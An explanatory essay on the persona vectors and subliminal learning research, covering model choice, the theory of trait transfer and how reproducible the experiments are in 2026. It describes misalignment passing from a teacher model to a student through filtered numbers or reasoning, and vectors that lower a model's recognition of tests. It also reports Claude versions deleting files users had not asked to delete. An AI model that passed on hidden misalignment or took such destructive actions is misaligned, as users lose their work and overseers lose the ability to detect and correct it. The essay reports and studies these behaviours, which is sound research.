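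Researchers who subtract a vector after training can try many strengths on one trained model. Preventative steering applies the vector during training, so every strength requires a new run. Tang and colleagues tested 13 strengths, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25, for two traits on three models. That made 78 combinations, even though they ran each one only once and left out the trait "evil". Researchers then have to test every trained model. For hallucination alone, Chen and Arditi collected 200 responses at each setting and had GPT-4.1-mini score them all.

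All this work takes more memory and computation on a larger model. Software commonly stores each parameter in two bytes, so a model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes and one with eight billion about 16. Either fits on a single graphics card, even during LoRA training. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, which in 2025 usually meant dividing it among several cards, and it needs roughly ten times as much computation per token. A fellow's computing budget would have covered far fewer strengths, traits and datasets with a model of that size.

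Small models were convenient, but the method did not require them. Computing a vector involves no training, so researchers can do it on much larger models with a reasonable amount of compute. Lambert describes later work by Lu and colleagues, who used the same extraction method on models including Llama 3.3 70B to find vectors for more than 275 character types, such as teacher, chef and trickster.

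### Could Anthropic's staff have used Claude?

Anthropic has everything it needs to run the method on Claude. The fellows could have given their code to their mentor, Jack Lindsey, who worked at the company. He or a colleague could have run it on Claude and returned only the scores, without revealing Claude's parameters to anyone outside Anthropic. The need for activations therefore doesn't explain why the fellows' paper has no Claude results.

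This is a strong objection, and Anthropic's earlier research makes it stronger. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes how Anthropic staff strengthened and weakened features inside Claude 3 Sonnet. When they turned up a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge. They had found these features by a different method, but steering with them works in much the same way as steering with a persona vector. Anthropic could therefore steer Claude well before the first fellows arrived.

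In September 2025, nearly two months after the persona vectors announcement, Anthropic described something closer to the fellows' method in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Staff made vectors by subtracting Claude's activations on one prompt from its activations on an opposite one. For example, one prompt stated that a scenario was real and the other that it was fictional. They then steered Claude away from these directions to see how it behaved when it was less likely to recognize a test. These vectors represented beliefs about the situation rather than character traits, and each came from a single pair of prompts instead of many responses.

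By April 2026 Anthropic had applied persona vectors to Claude. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported extracting vectors for personality traits and character types from the model, citing the fellows' paper for the method. Its staff used the vectors to study destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files the user had not asked the model to delete. They cut off records of real sessions just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there with different vectors added. Adding the vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often.

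The staff also measured the same kinds of vectors without steering. The vectors were less active before a destructive action than before a harmless alternative in a similar session. All these experiments used earlier versions of the model, in which the problem was more common than in the final version.

Anthropic's staff could therefore use persona vectors on Claude, and they eventually did, for both monitoring and steering. The analysis of destructive actions did not involve preventative steering or a search for harmful training data, though Anthropic may have tried either on Claude without publishing the results. The August 2025 announcement does not mention a test on Claude, so it is unknown whether the staff tried one while the fellows were working.

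The amount of work may have been a factor. To extract a vector from Claude and steer with it, a staff member would have had to run the model on a few thousand prompts and responses. To repeat the preventative experiments, someone would have had to change Anthropic's training software to add the vector, then fine-tune Claude dozens of times on data designed to make it worse. A mentor could easily have agreed to the first but not the second, particularly for a six-month project that could produce a publishable result with Qwen. This would explain why the training experiments used only small open models, but it doesn't explain as well why there wasn't even a brief steering test on Claude.

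## Subliminal learning: why the method needed trainable models with a shared base

Cloud and colleagues could demonstrate subliminal learning in a language model without seeing its activations. They needed to prompt a model, fine-tune a copy of it on text they chose, and repeat this with several other models. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI sold ordinary customers the access to do all of this. Anthropic's customers could fine-tune only one older Claude model, but the common explanation that nobody outside the company could train Claude is still wrong.

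### From teacher to student

Cloud and colleagues created a teacher model by using a system prompt to give GPT-4.1 nano a preference for owls, though fine-tuning also worked. They then asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. They kept only answers with one to ten whole numbers from 0 to 999 in an approved format, which removed 23% to 38% of the GPT-4.1 nano teachers' answers.

The experiments use modest amounts of data. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reused the team's software and had each teacher generate 30,000 answers. After filtering, they kept 10,000 so that every student trained on the same amount of data.

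Cloud and colleagues compared each student with the original model and with a control student, whose teacher had no owl prompt, in case training on numbers alone changed a model's favorite animal. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, followed the same procedure with a teacher that loved cats. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the cat in 3.1% of 2,000 answers, the control student in 2.9%, and the student of the cat-loving teacher in 91.1%. Training on numbers alone barely changed how often the model chose the cat, so the increase must come from something in the cat-loving teacher's numbers.

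Lists of numbers also transmitted the preference unusually well. Li and colleagues kept the training the same but changed what they asked the teacher. A student trained on answers to random gibberish chose the cat 63.1% of the time, and one trained on answers to medical questions chose it 34.3% of the time.

To test whether a teacher could pass on misalignment, Cloud and colleagues used one that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the teacher's output, and the student still gave harmful answers more often. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

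Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that the filter might have missed some hint of the trait. The team had looked for such hints by reading many examples and asking language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably found the trait. According to Alex Cloud, even the model that wrote the numbers could not identify the trait behind them better than chance. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

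These failures do not prove that the data contained no hint, since a better detector might find one. Training a different model on the same numbers gave stronger evidence. If the numbers had hinted at owls through ordinary meaning, any capable model should have been able to learn from them.

### Transfer between different models

Qwen2.5 did not acquire the preference of a GPT-4.1 nano teacher, and preferences also did not transfer between most pairs of different OpenAI models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which each acquired animal preferences from numbers the other generated.

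Cloud and colleagues thought this was probably because OpenAI had trained both models from the same checkpoint, a saved set of parameters. As evidence, they cited a podcast interview in which an OpenAI developer said that the full-sized GPT-4.1 came from an older pretrained model, whereas the mini and nano versions did not. The developer apparently did not say that GPT-4o came from that older model too. Researchers with both models' parameters could have compared them directly, but customers of a closed model have to rely on what the company says.

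Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a similar pattern in open-weight models. They computed the vector by which a system prompt shifts a model's activations, then checked whether adding the vector helped the model predict text written under such a prompt. A model's own vector usually helped it predict its own numbers, but steering OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with its own vector made it worse at predicting Qwen's. The vectors did help each of two OLMo versions, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length, predict the other's numbers. This fits the explanation for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, although Blank and colleagues measured predictions in this test and did not train a student on another model's numbers.

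The limit applies to data without relevant meaning. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transfer between different models when the teacher answers open-ended questions instead of writing numbers. Another model can learn from the meaning of these answers even if no single answer mentions the trait, so this result doesn't contradict the failed transfer with numbers.

### Why imitation moves a student toward its teacher

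Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

Let θ₀ be the parameters of the base model and θ₀ + D those of the teacher, where D is a small change. Let f(θ) be the list of outputs that a model with parameters θ gives for the training inputs. J is the table of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the parameters, with one row for each output and one column for each parameter. For a small D,

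f(θ₀ + D) ≈ f(θ₀) + JD

The student starts at θ₀, so the teacher's outputs differ from its own by about JD. Suppose the student trains to reduce half the squared difference. The first step of gradient descent, which changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest, is

s = η JᵀJD

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The inner product of this step with D shows whether it goes toward the teacher:

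D · s = η |JD|²

A squared length is never negative, so the step cannot point away from the teacher. Language models train with a different measure of error that weights some outputs more than others, but the inner product still cannot be negative.

For example, take a linear model that multiplies each of two inputs by its own parameter and adds the results. The teacher differs from the base by D = (1, 1), and the student trains on one input pair, (1, 0.5). Here J is (1, 0.5), so the teacher's output is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 higher than the student's. The student's step is proportional to 1.5 × (1, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.75), whose inner product with D is 2.25, which is 1.5².

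The second parameter moves too, and this is how a trait can spread. Suppose the input (0, 1) represents the question about a favorite animal, so the output depends only on the second parameter. The student has never trained on this question, but its answer shifts toward the teacher's. If training continues until the student matches the teacher on (1, 0.5), its parameters will have moved by (1.2, 0.6), and its answer to the animal question will have moved 60% of the way to the teacher's.

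The theorem also applies to the trait itself. If a single training step on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl" produced the teacher, D points in the direction that lowers the model's loss on that sentence. If the steps are small enough, a student that moves along D at all will also have a lower loss on it.

The owl experiment is only loosely connected to this proof. Its main teacher had a system prompt and the same parameters as the student, so the theorem's D was zero. The students also trained on text sampled from the teacher, a noisy version of its outputs, and the researchers had filtered that text. One co-author said in an online discussion of the paper that they would not have predicted the results from the theorem alone.

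Blank and colleagues offer a possible explanation of how prompted teachers transmit a trait. They found that the owl prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, which has the same effect as changing a constant term in one layer. When they removed this vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they added it to a model without the prompt, that model's numbers transmitted the trait. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector, but they saw this lead to subliminal learning only with low-rank training such as LoRA. A team using a prompting and fine-tuning service could have shown that the trait passes to the student, but could not have analyzed the mechanism this way.

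### What changes with a different base

The proof uses J twice, once for the teacher's change in output and once for the student's response. If the student has another base, with its own table of derivatives K, its first step is

s = η Kᵀ(JD + g)

where g is the difference between the two bases' outputs before anyone gave the teacher a trait. This difference can easily be larger than JD, in which case the student mostly learns to write numbers like the other model. Even when g is zero, the product KᵀJ has no guaranteed sign.

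In the example, a second base could give the same output as the first but process the text differently, so that K is (0.5, −1). To raise its output by 1.5, a student with this base takes a step proportional to 1.5 × (0.5, −1) = (0.75, −1.5). The inner product with D is 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75, so the step points away from the teacher. The student learns the same numbers, but the parameter behind the animal question moves the wrong way. If the models have different architectures, as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 presumably do, their parameters do not correspond one to one, so "toward the teacher" has no clear meaning.

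*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a less formal version of this argument. It treats the teacher that generates the data as essentially a random network, which turns a preference into arbitrary changes in the numbers. In this account, training on those numbers recovers the same preference only if the student has the same network. This would also explain why Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect, even though the individual numbers stay the same.

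### The digit classifier

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a very small network, where they could choose the starting parameters. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The network produces ten scores, one for each digit, and a few extra scores that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognize digits using only the ten digit scores. The student starts from the same random parameters and still learns to recognize digits, even though it trains only to match the teacher's extra scores, on inputs that contain no handwritten digits.

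In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times with three extra scores and images of random noise. The students identified 55% of the test digits correctly on average (range 26% to 76%), compared with about 10% for guessing. The transfer is possible because the digit scores and the extra scores depend on the same earlier layers. Training the teacher to recognize digits changes those layers, which also changes its extra scores.

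In Li and colleagues' version of the experiment, students that started from the teacher's initial parameters reached 75.16% accuracy, while students that started from other random parameters reached 9.52%. All the networks had the same architecture, so a difference in design cannot explain the failure.

The theorem covers only the first training step, and a real student takes many. Kitkana and Arora checked every step and found that 78% pointed at least slightly in a direction that also improved digit recognition. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. When they removed this overlap from each step, the student matched the extra scores as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. A very small bias in each step, repeated throughout training, was therefore enough to produce the effect in this network. Nobody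 has shown in the same way that such a bias explains the results with GPT-4.1.

### When students do not acquire the trait

A shared base makes subliminal learning possible, but does not guarantee that a student will show any particular trait. In the linear example, the teacher and the base give the same output for the input (1, −1) because the two changes in D cancel out, so training on that input doesn't change the student. With the input (1, −0.5), the student's step is proportional to (0.5, −0.25). This step still has a positive inner product with D, but it moves the second parameter, and the student's answer to the animal question, away from the teacher's.

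In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found something similar in small conventional networks, which they compared with quantum ones. They taught a network to recognize both digits and clothing, then trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the original network and was trained to match the teacher's digit scores on ordinary digit images. In a narrow, fully connected network, the student made the clothing mistake about 41% as often as the teacher. In two small convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in images, almost nothing transferred. Zhang and Chen attribute the difference to how much of the teacher's change is visible in the outputs the student imitates. They also found that a very large change in the teacher can weaken transfer, because the approximation behind the theorem holds only near the shared starting point.

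Some traits also fail to transmit between language models. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector from the system prompt directly did not make the model prefer the animal, and the students did not acquire the preference either. The teacher's vector can pass to the student without noticeably affecting the student's answers. The original team also failed to transmit some traits, including a tendency to seek wealth.

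The student may also acquire traits other than the teacher's exact one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colors, and found that related traits often rose together and that a competing trait often gained more than the teacher's own. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control student did. Their Ministral students, which also shared a base with their teachers, showed almost no effect. A team that had tried just one animal on one model could easily have missed subliminal learning, so it helped to be able to train many students cheaply.

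### The access the experiment required

Prompting and fine-tuning access were enough for every step. The researchers could ask the company to fine-tune the same version of the model that had written the numbers, so they didn't need the parameters to ensure that teacher and student shared a base.

One trainable model is enough to show that an owl preference can transfer. To show that the transfer depends on a shared base, the team needed at least two different bases, and the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o result required two separately named models built from the same base. The experiments also require many students. Five animals and five trees with three training runs each make 30 students before any controls. Testing every pairing of four models as teacher and student takes 16 combinations, and five runs of each would add 80 students.

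OpenAI's fine-tuning service suited this well. Customers could already fine-tune GPT-4o in 2024. When GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, Microsoft promised in *Announcing the GPT-4.1 model series for Azure AI Foundry developers* that fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would be available on its cloud service within the week. In May, OpenAI added fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 nano, which its *Fine-tuning updates* called "our fastest, cheapest model". McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* that this was open to every paid level of the API.

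Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano for their main animal experiments and announced their results on July 22. Unless OpenAI gave them early access, they fine-tuned all the student models for those experiments in less than three months. They could work this quickly partly because OpenAI ran the training on its own machines.

The cost was also small. AIN's *OpenAI has introduced a new set of GPT-4.1 models* (2025) gives GPT-4.1 nano's launch prices as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. If each request for numbers takes about 100 tokens and each answer about 50, a teacher's 30,000 answers cost roughly 90 cents. The full GPT-4.1 was 20 times as expensive, so the same answers would cost about $18. Training and questioning a student cost extra, but a fellow's research budget could cover many students.

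OpenAI has since closed the service for these models, but in early 2025 the closure was not yet a practical concern. A team could also have run the whole language-model experiment on open-weight models, as van der Weijden and colleagues later did. The method therefore explains why the team needed models it could train, but not why it used OpenAI's for most of the work.

### Earlier work by the same researchers

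Three of the co-authors, Jan Betley, Anna Sztyber-Betley and Owain Evans, had worked on the insecure-code study that first reported emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes that study's effects as strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The subliminal learning team used a similar mix, with OpenAI models for most experiments and a Qwen model as an open-weight comparison. The team also took its method of making a misaligned teacher from the insecure-code research.

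Two earlier papers that Evans co-wrote also fine-tuned models other than Claude. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's first LLaMA models to see whether a model can use facts from its training that are absent from the prompt. *Looking Inward* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to study whether models can predict their own behavior, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce some of the training examples.

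By 2025 these researchers had software, datasets and test questions that worked with OpenAI's service, and they knew that GPT-4o became misaligned when they trained it on insecure code. Continuing with OpenAI's models would have been natural, though this is an inference from their publications, because the announcement gives no reason. Their habit of using OpenAI's models may also reflect what was available, since Anthropic offered no public fine-tuning when they wrote the 2023 paper.

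### Could the team have fine-tuned Claude?

The team could have fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced a preview on July 10, 2024, for which customers had to request access. The service became generally available on November 1, according to an update to the post. Any Bedrock customer could therefore use it by the time the first fellows started work in March 2025, although Anthropic's help page for outside researchers describes it as a preview. The fellowship's rule would have allowed it too, because Bedrock is a public service with an API.

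The owl experiment would have fit within Bedrock's technical limits. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*, customers could upload between 32 and 10,000 training examples, and each student in the subliminal learning experiments trained on 10,000 lists of numbers. A researcher could have given Claude 3 Haiku an owl prompt, collected the numbers it generated, fine-tuned a private copy of the same model on them, and asked the copy about its favorite animal. It is unclear from the announcement whether the team considered this.

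The main drawback of using Claude was that customers could fine-tune only one model, Claude 3 Haiku, so the team could not have tested transfer from one Claude model to another. It could have trained Qwen on Claude's numbers and Claude on Qwen's, which would have been a fair test of two different bases, but it could not have found a Claude equivalent of the link between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Claude 3 Haiku was also the smallest model of a generation that Anthropic had already replaced. This may have made it less attractive to researchers who wanted to show a risk in current systems, though GPT-4.1 nano, the model they used most, was also the weakest of its series.

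Using the finished students would also have been more awkward. AWS required customers to buy Provisioned Throughput, which is reserved computing capacity, before they could query a fine-tuned model. Customers chose a commitment term and paid for the capacity over time, however few questions the model answered. OpenAI charged by the token, so asking a student a few thousand short questions cost little, and an idle student cost nothing. With dozens of students to test, the team would have had to schedule its use of Bedrock carefully to avoid paying for idle capacity. AWS's post gives no prices, so the size of the difference is uncertain, and the extra cost of testing only one or two owl students might have been manageable.

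The usage terms are harder to compare. Neither Anthropic's nor AWS's announcement covers whether a customer could deliberately train Claude to be misaligned. Researchers had already trained GPT-4o on insecure code through OpenAI's service. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a later repetition on the same model, with more misaligned behavior on all six tests. OpenAI's checks therefore did not stop this kind of training. Anthropic might have exempted fellows from its usage policy for similar work on Claude.

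Anthropic also said that its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 models' "low risk of harmful outputs". If that was true even for data meant to cause harm, the researchers might not have been able to make a misaligned Claude teacher. And if a student had stayed well-behaved, they could not have told whether subliminal learning had failed or Anthropic's safeguards had worked. They already knew GPT-4o could become misaligned, so it did not pose this problem. This is a good reason to have avoided Claude for the misalignment experiments but a poor one for the animal experiments, since the concern hardly applies to a fondness for owls.

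The range of models seems the most important of these possible reasons, because the claim about a shared base depends on comparing several models. The collaborators' experience with OpenAI's service probably came next, and the cost of reserved capacity would have mattered more as the number of student models grew. All three reasons are inferences from what the experiment needed and what the companies sold. They help explain why a team would build its study on OpenAI's models, but are less helpful in explaining why it didn't report even one owl test on Claude 3 Haiku.

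## Reproducibility: which experiments can still be rerun

Using OpenAI's models made the subliminal learning study quick and cheap in 2025, but as of December 2026 hardly anyone can repeat its main experiments. The persona vectors team used models that anyone could download, so its experiments are almost as easy to repeat now as when Anthropic announced them.

A rerun repeats the same procedure on the same model. For subliminal learning, this means repeating the owl experiment on GPT-4.1 nano. For persona vectors, it means recomputing the "evil" vector from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and steering with it. A replication tests the same claim with a different model, kind of data or procedure. Tang and colleagues did this when they tried preventative steering on a larger Qwen model. People can also inspect a procedure without running anything by reading its code, prompts and training data.

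A successful rerun shows that the original result was not an accident or a reporting error. A failed replication on a different model is harder to interpret, because that model may behave differently. Inspecting the code can reveal a mistake, such as a filter that lets the word "owl" through, but measuring how often a student model prefers owls requires running the experiment.

### Experiments on downloaded models

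A copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saved in 2025 has the same parameters today, and Alibaba cannot change or withdraw it. Cloud companies do stop hosting open-weight models. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* page lists March 30, 2027, as the end date on Bedrock for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the two models in the persona vectors study. A researcher who has the files can still run the model on another machine after that date.

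Anyone with a suitable graphics card can still rerun the main steps of the persona vectors study, but two supporting steps used closed models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts, and Anthropic retired it on February 19, 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 mini, which scored the answers, in January 2027.

Losing access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly matters to someone who has the prompts it wrote, because they are ordinary text. The team has a public code repository. A researcher who used another model to write new prompts would get a slightly different vector, and the experiment would be closer to a replication than a rerun.

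Losing the scoring model, GPT-4.1 mini, is a bigger problem, because every rerun produces new answers to score. A newer model might be stricter about what counts as sycophancy, and a researcher could mistake this for an effect of steering. Researchers could check for this by having both models score the same answers while GPT-4.1 mini is still available. An open-weight scoring model would prevent the problem from recurring.

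Cloud and colleagues linked to their subliminal learning code from the announcement. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it well documented and wrote that it "ran with minimal adaptation". They used it to rerun the animal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with ten animals, and confirmed the general pattern. The effects for the eagle, panda and phoenix were slightly larger than in the original, and the model chose the dragon more often even before training.

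The whole project, including its new experiments, took about 518 hours on RTX 4090 graphics cards. Each of its roughly 1,094 runs generated data, trained a student and tested it, taking about 28 minutes on average. At that rate, an experiment with ten animals and five students for each would take one card about a day.

A weakness of this rerun is that all five students for each animal trained on the same 10,000 lists of numbers. They had different random seeds, which set the starting values of the LoRA component and the order of the training examples. But Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the seed used to generate the numbers matters much more than the training seed. Five students trained on one dataset are therefore likely to resemble one another more than five complete reruns would, so the reported margins of error are probably too narrow.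 The animals that failed to transfer might have done better with new numbers. In a stricter rerun, the teacher would generate new numbers for each student.

Van der Weijden and colleagues also ran replications with new data and traits. When the teacher continued chess openings instead of lists of numbers, preferences still transferred, but generally less strongly. The filter checked only that the moves were in standard notation, and many were probably illegal, which may have weakened the effect. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student.

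Other researchers have used open-weight models to study subliminal learning. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a training method meant to reduce the effect, using five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each. Because the weights are published, other people can rerun the experiments without permission from a model provider.

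Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent subliminal learning with OpenAI's models but much less consistent effects with open-weight ones, as Nief and colleagues point out. The study's most convincing results, those from OpenAI's models, are therefore the hardest to rerun, and the open-weight results are not a full substitute for them.

### A reader's rerun on GPT-4.1 nano

While OpenAI's service was open, outsiders could rerun the main experiment. One reader of the announcement used OpenAI's API to train GPT-4.1 nano on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored owls, and reported reproducing the original finding. When he asked for a favorite animal in one lowercase word, the model's probability of answering "owl" rose from 66% before training to 93% after.

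The reader's numbers are weak evidence of the effect's size, because they come from a single question on which the original model already chose the owl most of the time, whereas Cloud and colleagues averaged over many questions. But he did show that someone with an ordinary OpenAI account could produce the effect. With his own student model, he could also ask questions the team had not reported, such as what its least favorite animal was.

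One reader looked for the examples used to fine-tune the owl-loving teacher and found none in the code or the paper. The team's Twitter announcement described a fine-tuned teacher, but the paper described a system prompt. A co-author explained that the main experiment used the prompt and that the appendix covered fine-tuned teachers. Without this explanation, someone could have rerun the wrong experiment.

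Another reader read some of the code written by an owl-loving teacher model and could not find a pattern. A third noted that the fine-tuning data was available on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. People can still inspect the data after OpenAI shuts down the models. With saved numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, someone could also train a new Qwen student and test again whether the preference fails to transfer.

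### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it extended the restriction to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models continue to work until OpenAI shuts down the models they are based on.

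OpenAI set a shutdown date of October 23, 2026 for GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions. In mid-November, GPT-4.1 nano was no longer on OpenAI's list of scheduled shutdowns. The list covers only future dates, so this is consistent with a shutdown on schedule but does not confirm it. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are due to shut down on January 14, 2027.

Someone new to fine-tuning therefore had less than ten months to rerun the main owl experiment after the team announced it in July 2025. In September 2026, van der Weijden and colleagues wrote that GPT-4.x fine-tuning was "no longer available". This was true for newcomers, though active customers could still train GPT-4.1 models.

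The table shows what people can rerun in December 2026, assuming the October shutdown went ahead. An active customer is an organization that OpenAI still allows to create training jobs.

| Experiment | Newcomer | Active customer |
|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | Yes |
| Subliminal learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | Yes |
| Subliminal learning in the small digit classifier | Yes | Yes |
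| Training Qwen on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano | Only with saved numbers | Only with saved numbers |
| Owl experiment on GPT-4.1 nano | No | No |
| Animal experiments on GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini | No | Yes, until January 6 |
| Training GPT-4.1 on numbers from GPT-4o | No | Yes, until January 6 |
| Training GPT-4o on numbers from GPT-4.1 | No | Probably not |

The last two rows differ because a teacher needs only a prompt, while a student needs fine-tuning. Active customers can still generate numbers with GPT-4o, but in June 2026 OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide listed only the three GPT-4.1 models as available for fine-tuning. They can therefore probably test transfer only from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, two models that Cloud and colleagues believed had a shared base.

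An active customer who trains a student on January 6 could use it for only eight days before its base model shuts down, and cannot download it. If OpenAI applies the 60-day rule continuously, customers whose only fine-tuned models were based on GPT-4.1 nano may lose access in late December.

The misalignment experiments may also be harder to rerun because OpenAI tests each newly trained model in 13 categories, including harassment, violence and advice on illegal acts. It blocks the model from use if too many answers in a category fail, but the guide does not give the thresholds. An owl-loving student would pass these tests, but a misaligned one might not, so a customer could be able to rerun the animal experiments on GPT-4.1 but not the misalignment experiments.

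Researchers cannot fully rely on OpenAI's notice periods either. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, but it announced the January shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. OpenAI also recommended GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement base model for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, and has since scheduled GPT-5.4 nano to shut down on April 1, 2027.

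Researchers may still be able to use these models after the shutdown dates. Some developers can ask OpenAI's sales team about dedicated capacity. A large company might pay for this to keep a product running, but someone checking an owl experiment is unlikely to. Microsoft has also offered fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 models through Azure, its cloud service, and may follow a different timetable.

### An undisclosed training procedure

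Even when OpenAI's fine-tuning service was open to everyone, its API gave customers no details of the training procedure. Nief and colleagues worked on open-weight models for this reason.

Van der Weijden and colleagues describe their Qwen experiments fully enough that anyone can copy the settings, or change one and keep the rest the same. They used LoRA with a rank of 8 on all the attention and feedforward tables, which contain most of the parameters in each layer. They set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 0.0002. They updated the student after every 66 examples and went through the 10,000 examples three times, for about 455 updates.

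It is unclear whether OpenAI trained all of the GPT-4.1 nano students' parameters or used something like LoRA, and if so at what rank. These choices may be crucial, since Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning in Qwen depended on the LoRA rank and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. If GPT-4.1 nano acquires a preference more reliably than Qwen, the reason could be the model or the training procedure, and nobody outside OpenAI can determine which.

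OpenAI could have changed its training software between 2025 and 2026 without customers noticing, even if the model name stayed the same. If a rerun had failed in 2026, it would have been hard to tell whether the original result was wrong or the service had changed.

OpenAI presumably trained the owl student and the control student the same way, so its undisclosed training procedure does not invalidate the original comparison. But the secrecy makes it harder to explain the effect and recreate the conditions on another model. OpenAI could still help by publishing the settings, even after the models are gone.

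### Would Claude have lasted longer?

The public record of Claude 3 Haiku, the only Claude model that customers could fine-tune at the time, suggests that Anthropic's fellows would not have avoided these problems by using Claude, even though Anthropic could keep its own models available for checking.

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026. Customers fine-tuned the model through Amazon Bedrock, which has a separate retirement schedule. AWS gave the model "Legacy" status in the US and most of its European regions on March 10, 2026, and retired it there on September 10. In six other regions, including Mumbai, São Paulo and central Canada, AWS scheduled its retirement for November 13 or 27.

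AWS does not allow new fine-tuning jobs on a model with Legacy status, so in the main regions nobody could start training a Claude 3 Haiku student after March 10, 2026. OpenAI accepted new fine-tuning customers for about two months longer and existing ones for about ten. An owl study on Claude 3 Haiku would have become impossible to rerun before the study on GPT-4.1 nano.

Anthropic recommends Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement, but the retirement notice does not cover fine-tuning. It is unclear whether the public can fine-tune any current Claude model. Even if it can, an owl experiment on a newer Claude model would replicate the original experiment rather than rerun it.

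Anthropic acknowledges that researchers "lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies" when it retires them. It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. However, it gives no date, and making a model available for prompting would not necessarily bring back fine-tuning.

Experiments that need only prompting access can become harder to rerun too. Anthropic's newer Claude models reject requests that set a non-default temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. An older study that changed the temperature therefore can't be repeated on these models with the same setting.

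### Experiments inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff could have used internal access to run both studies on Claude. Readers would have learned more about Claude, but no outsider could have rerun the experiments. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues' work on emotion vectors needed the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which outsiders never had. Anthropic retired the model from its own API on November 30, 2026, so outsiders can no longer even send it questions there, though AWS plans to keep it on Bedrock until April 2027.

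Anthropic is preserving the weights of its publicly released models, so its staff could rerun an experiment on a retired Claude model years later if they also kept the code and data. Outside researchers who want to repeat the GPT-4.1 nano experiments don't have access to that model's weights.

A rerun by the same company is still a weaker check than one by outside researchers. Its staff may share the original team's assumptions and use the same internal software, along with any errors in it. The company also has an interest in what people believe about its product. Anthropic could reduce this problem by letting independent researchers run tests on its servers, but it would decide who could take part and what they could see.

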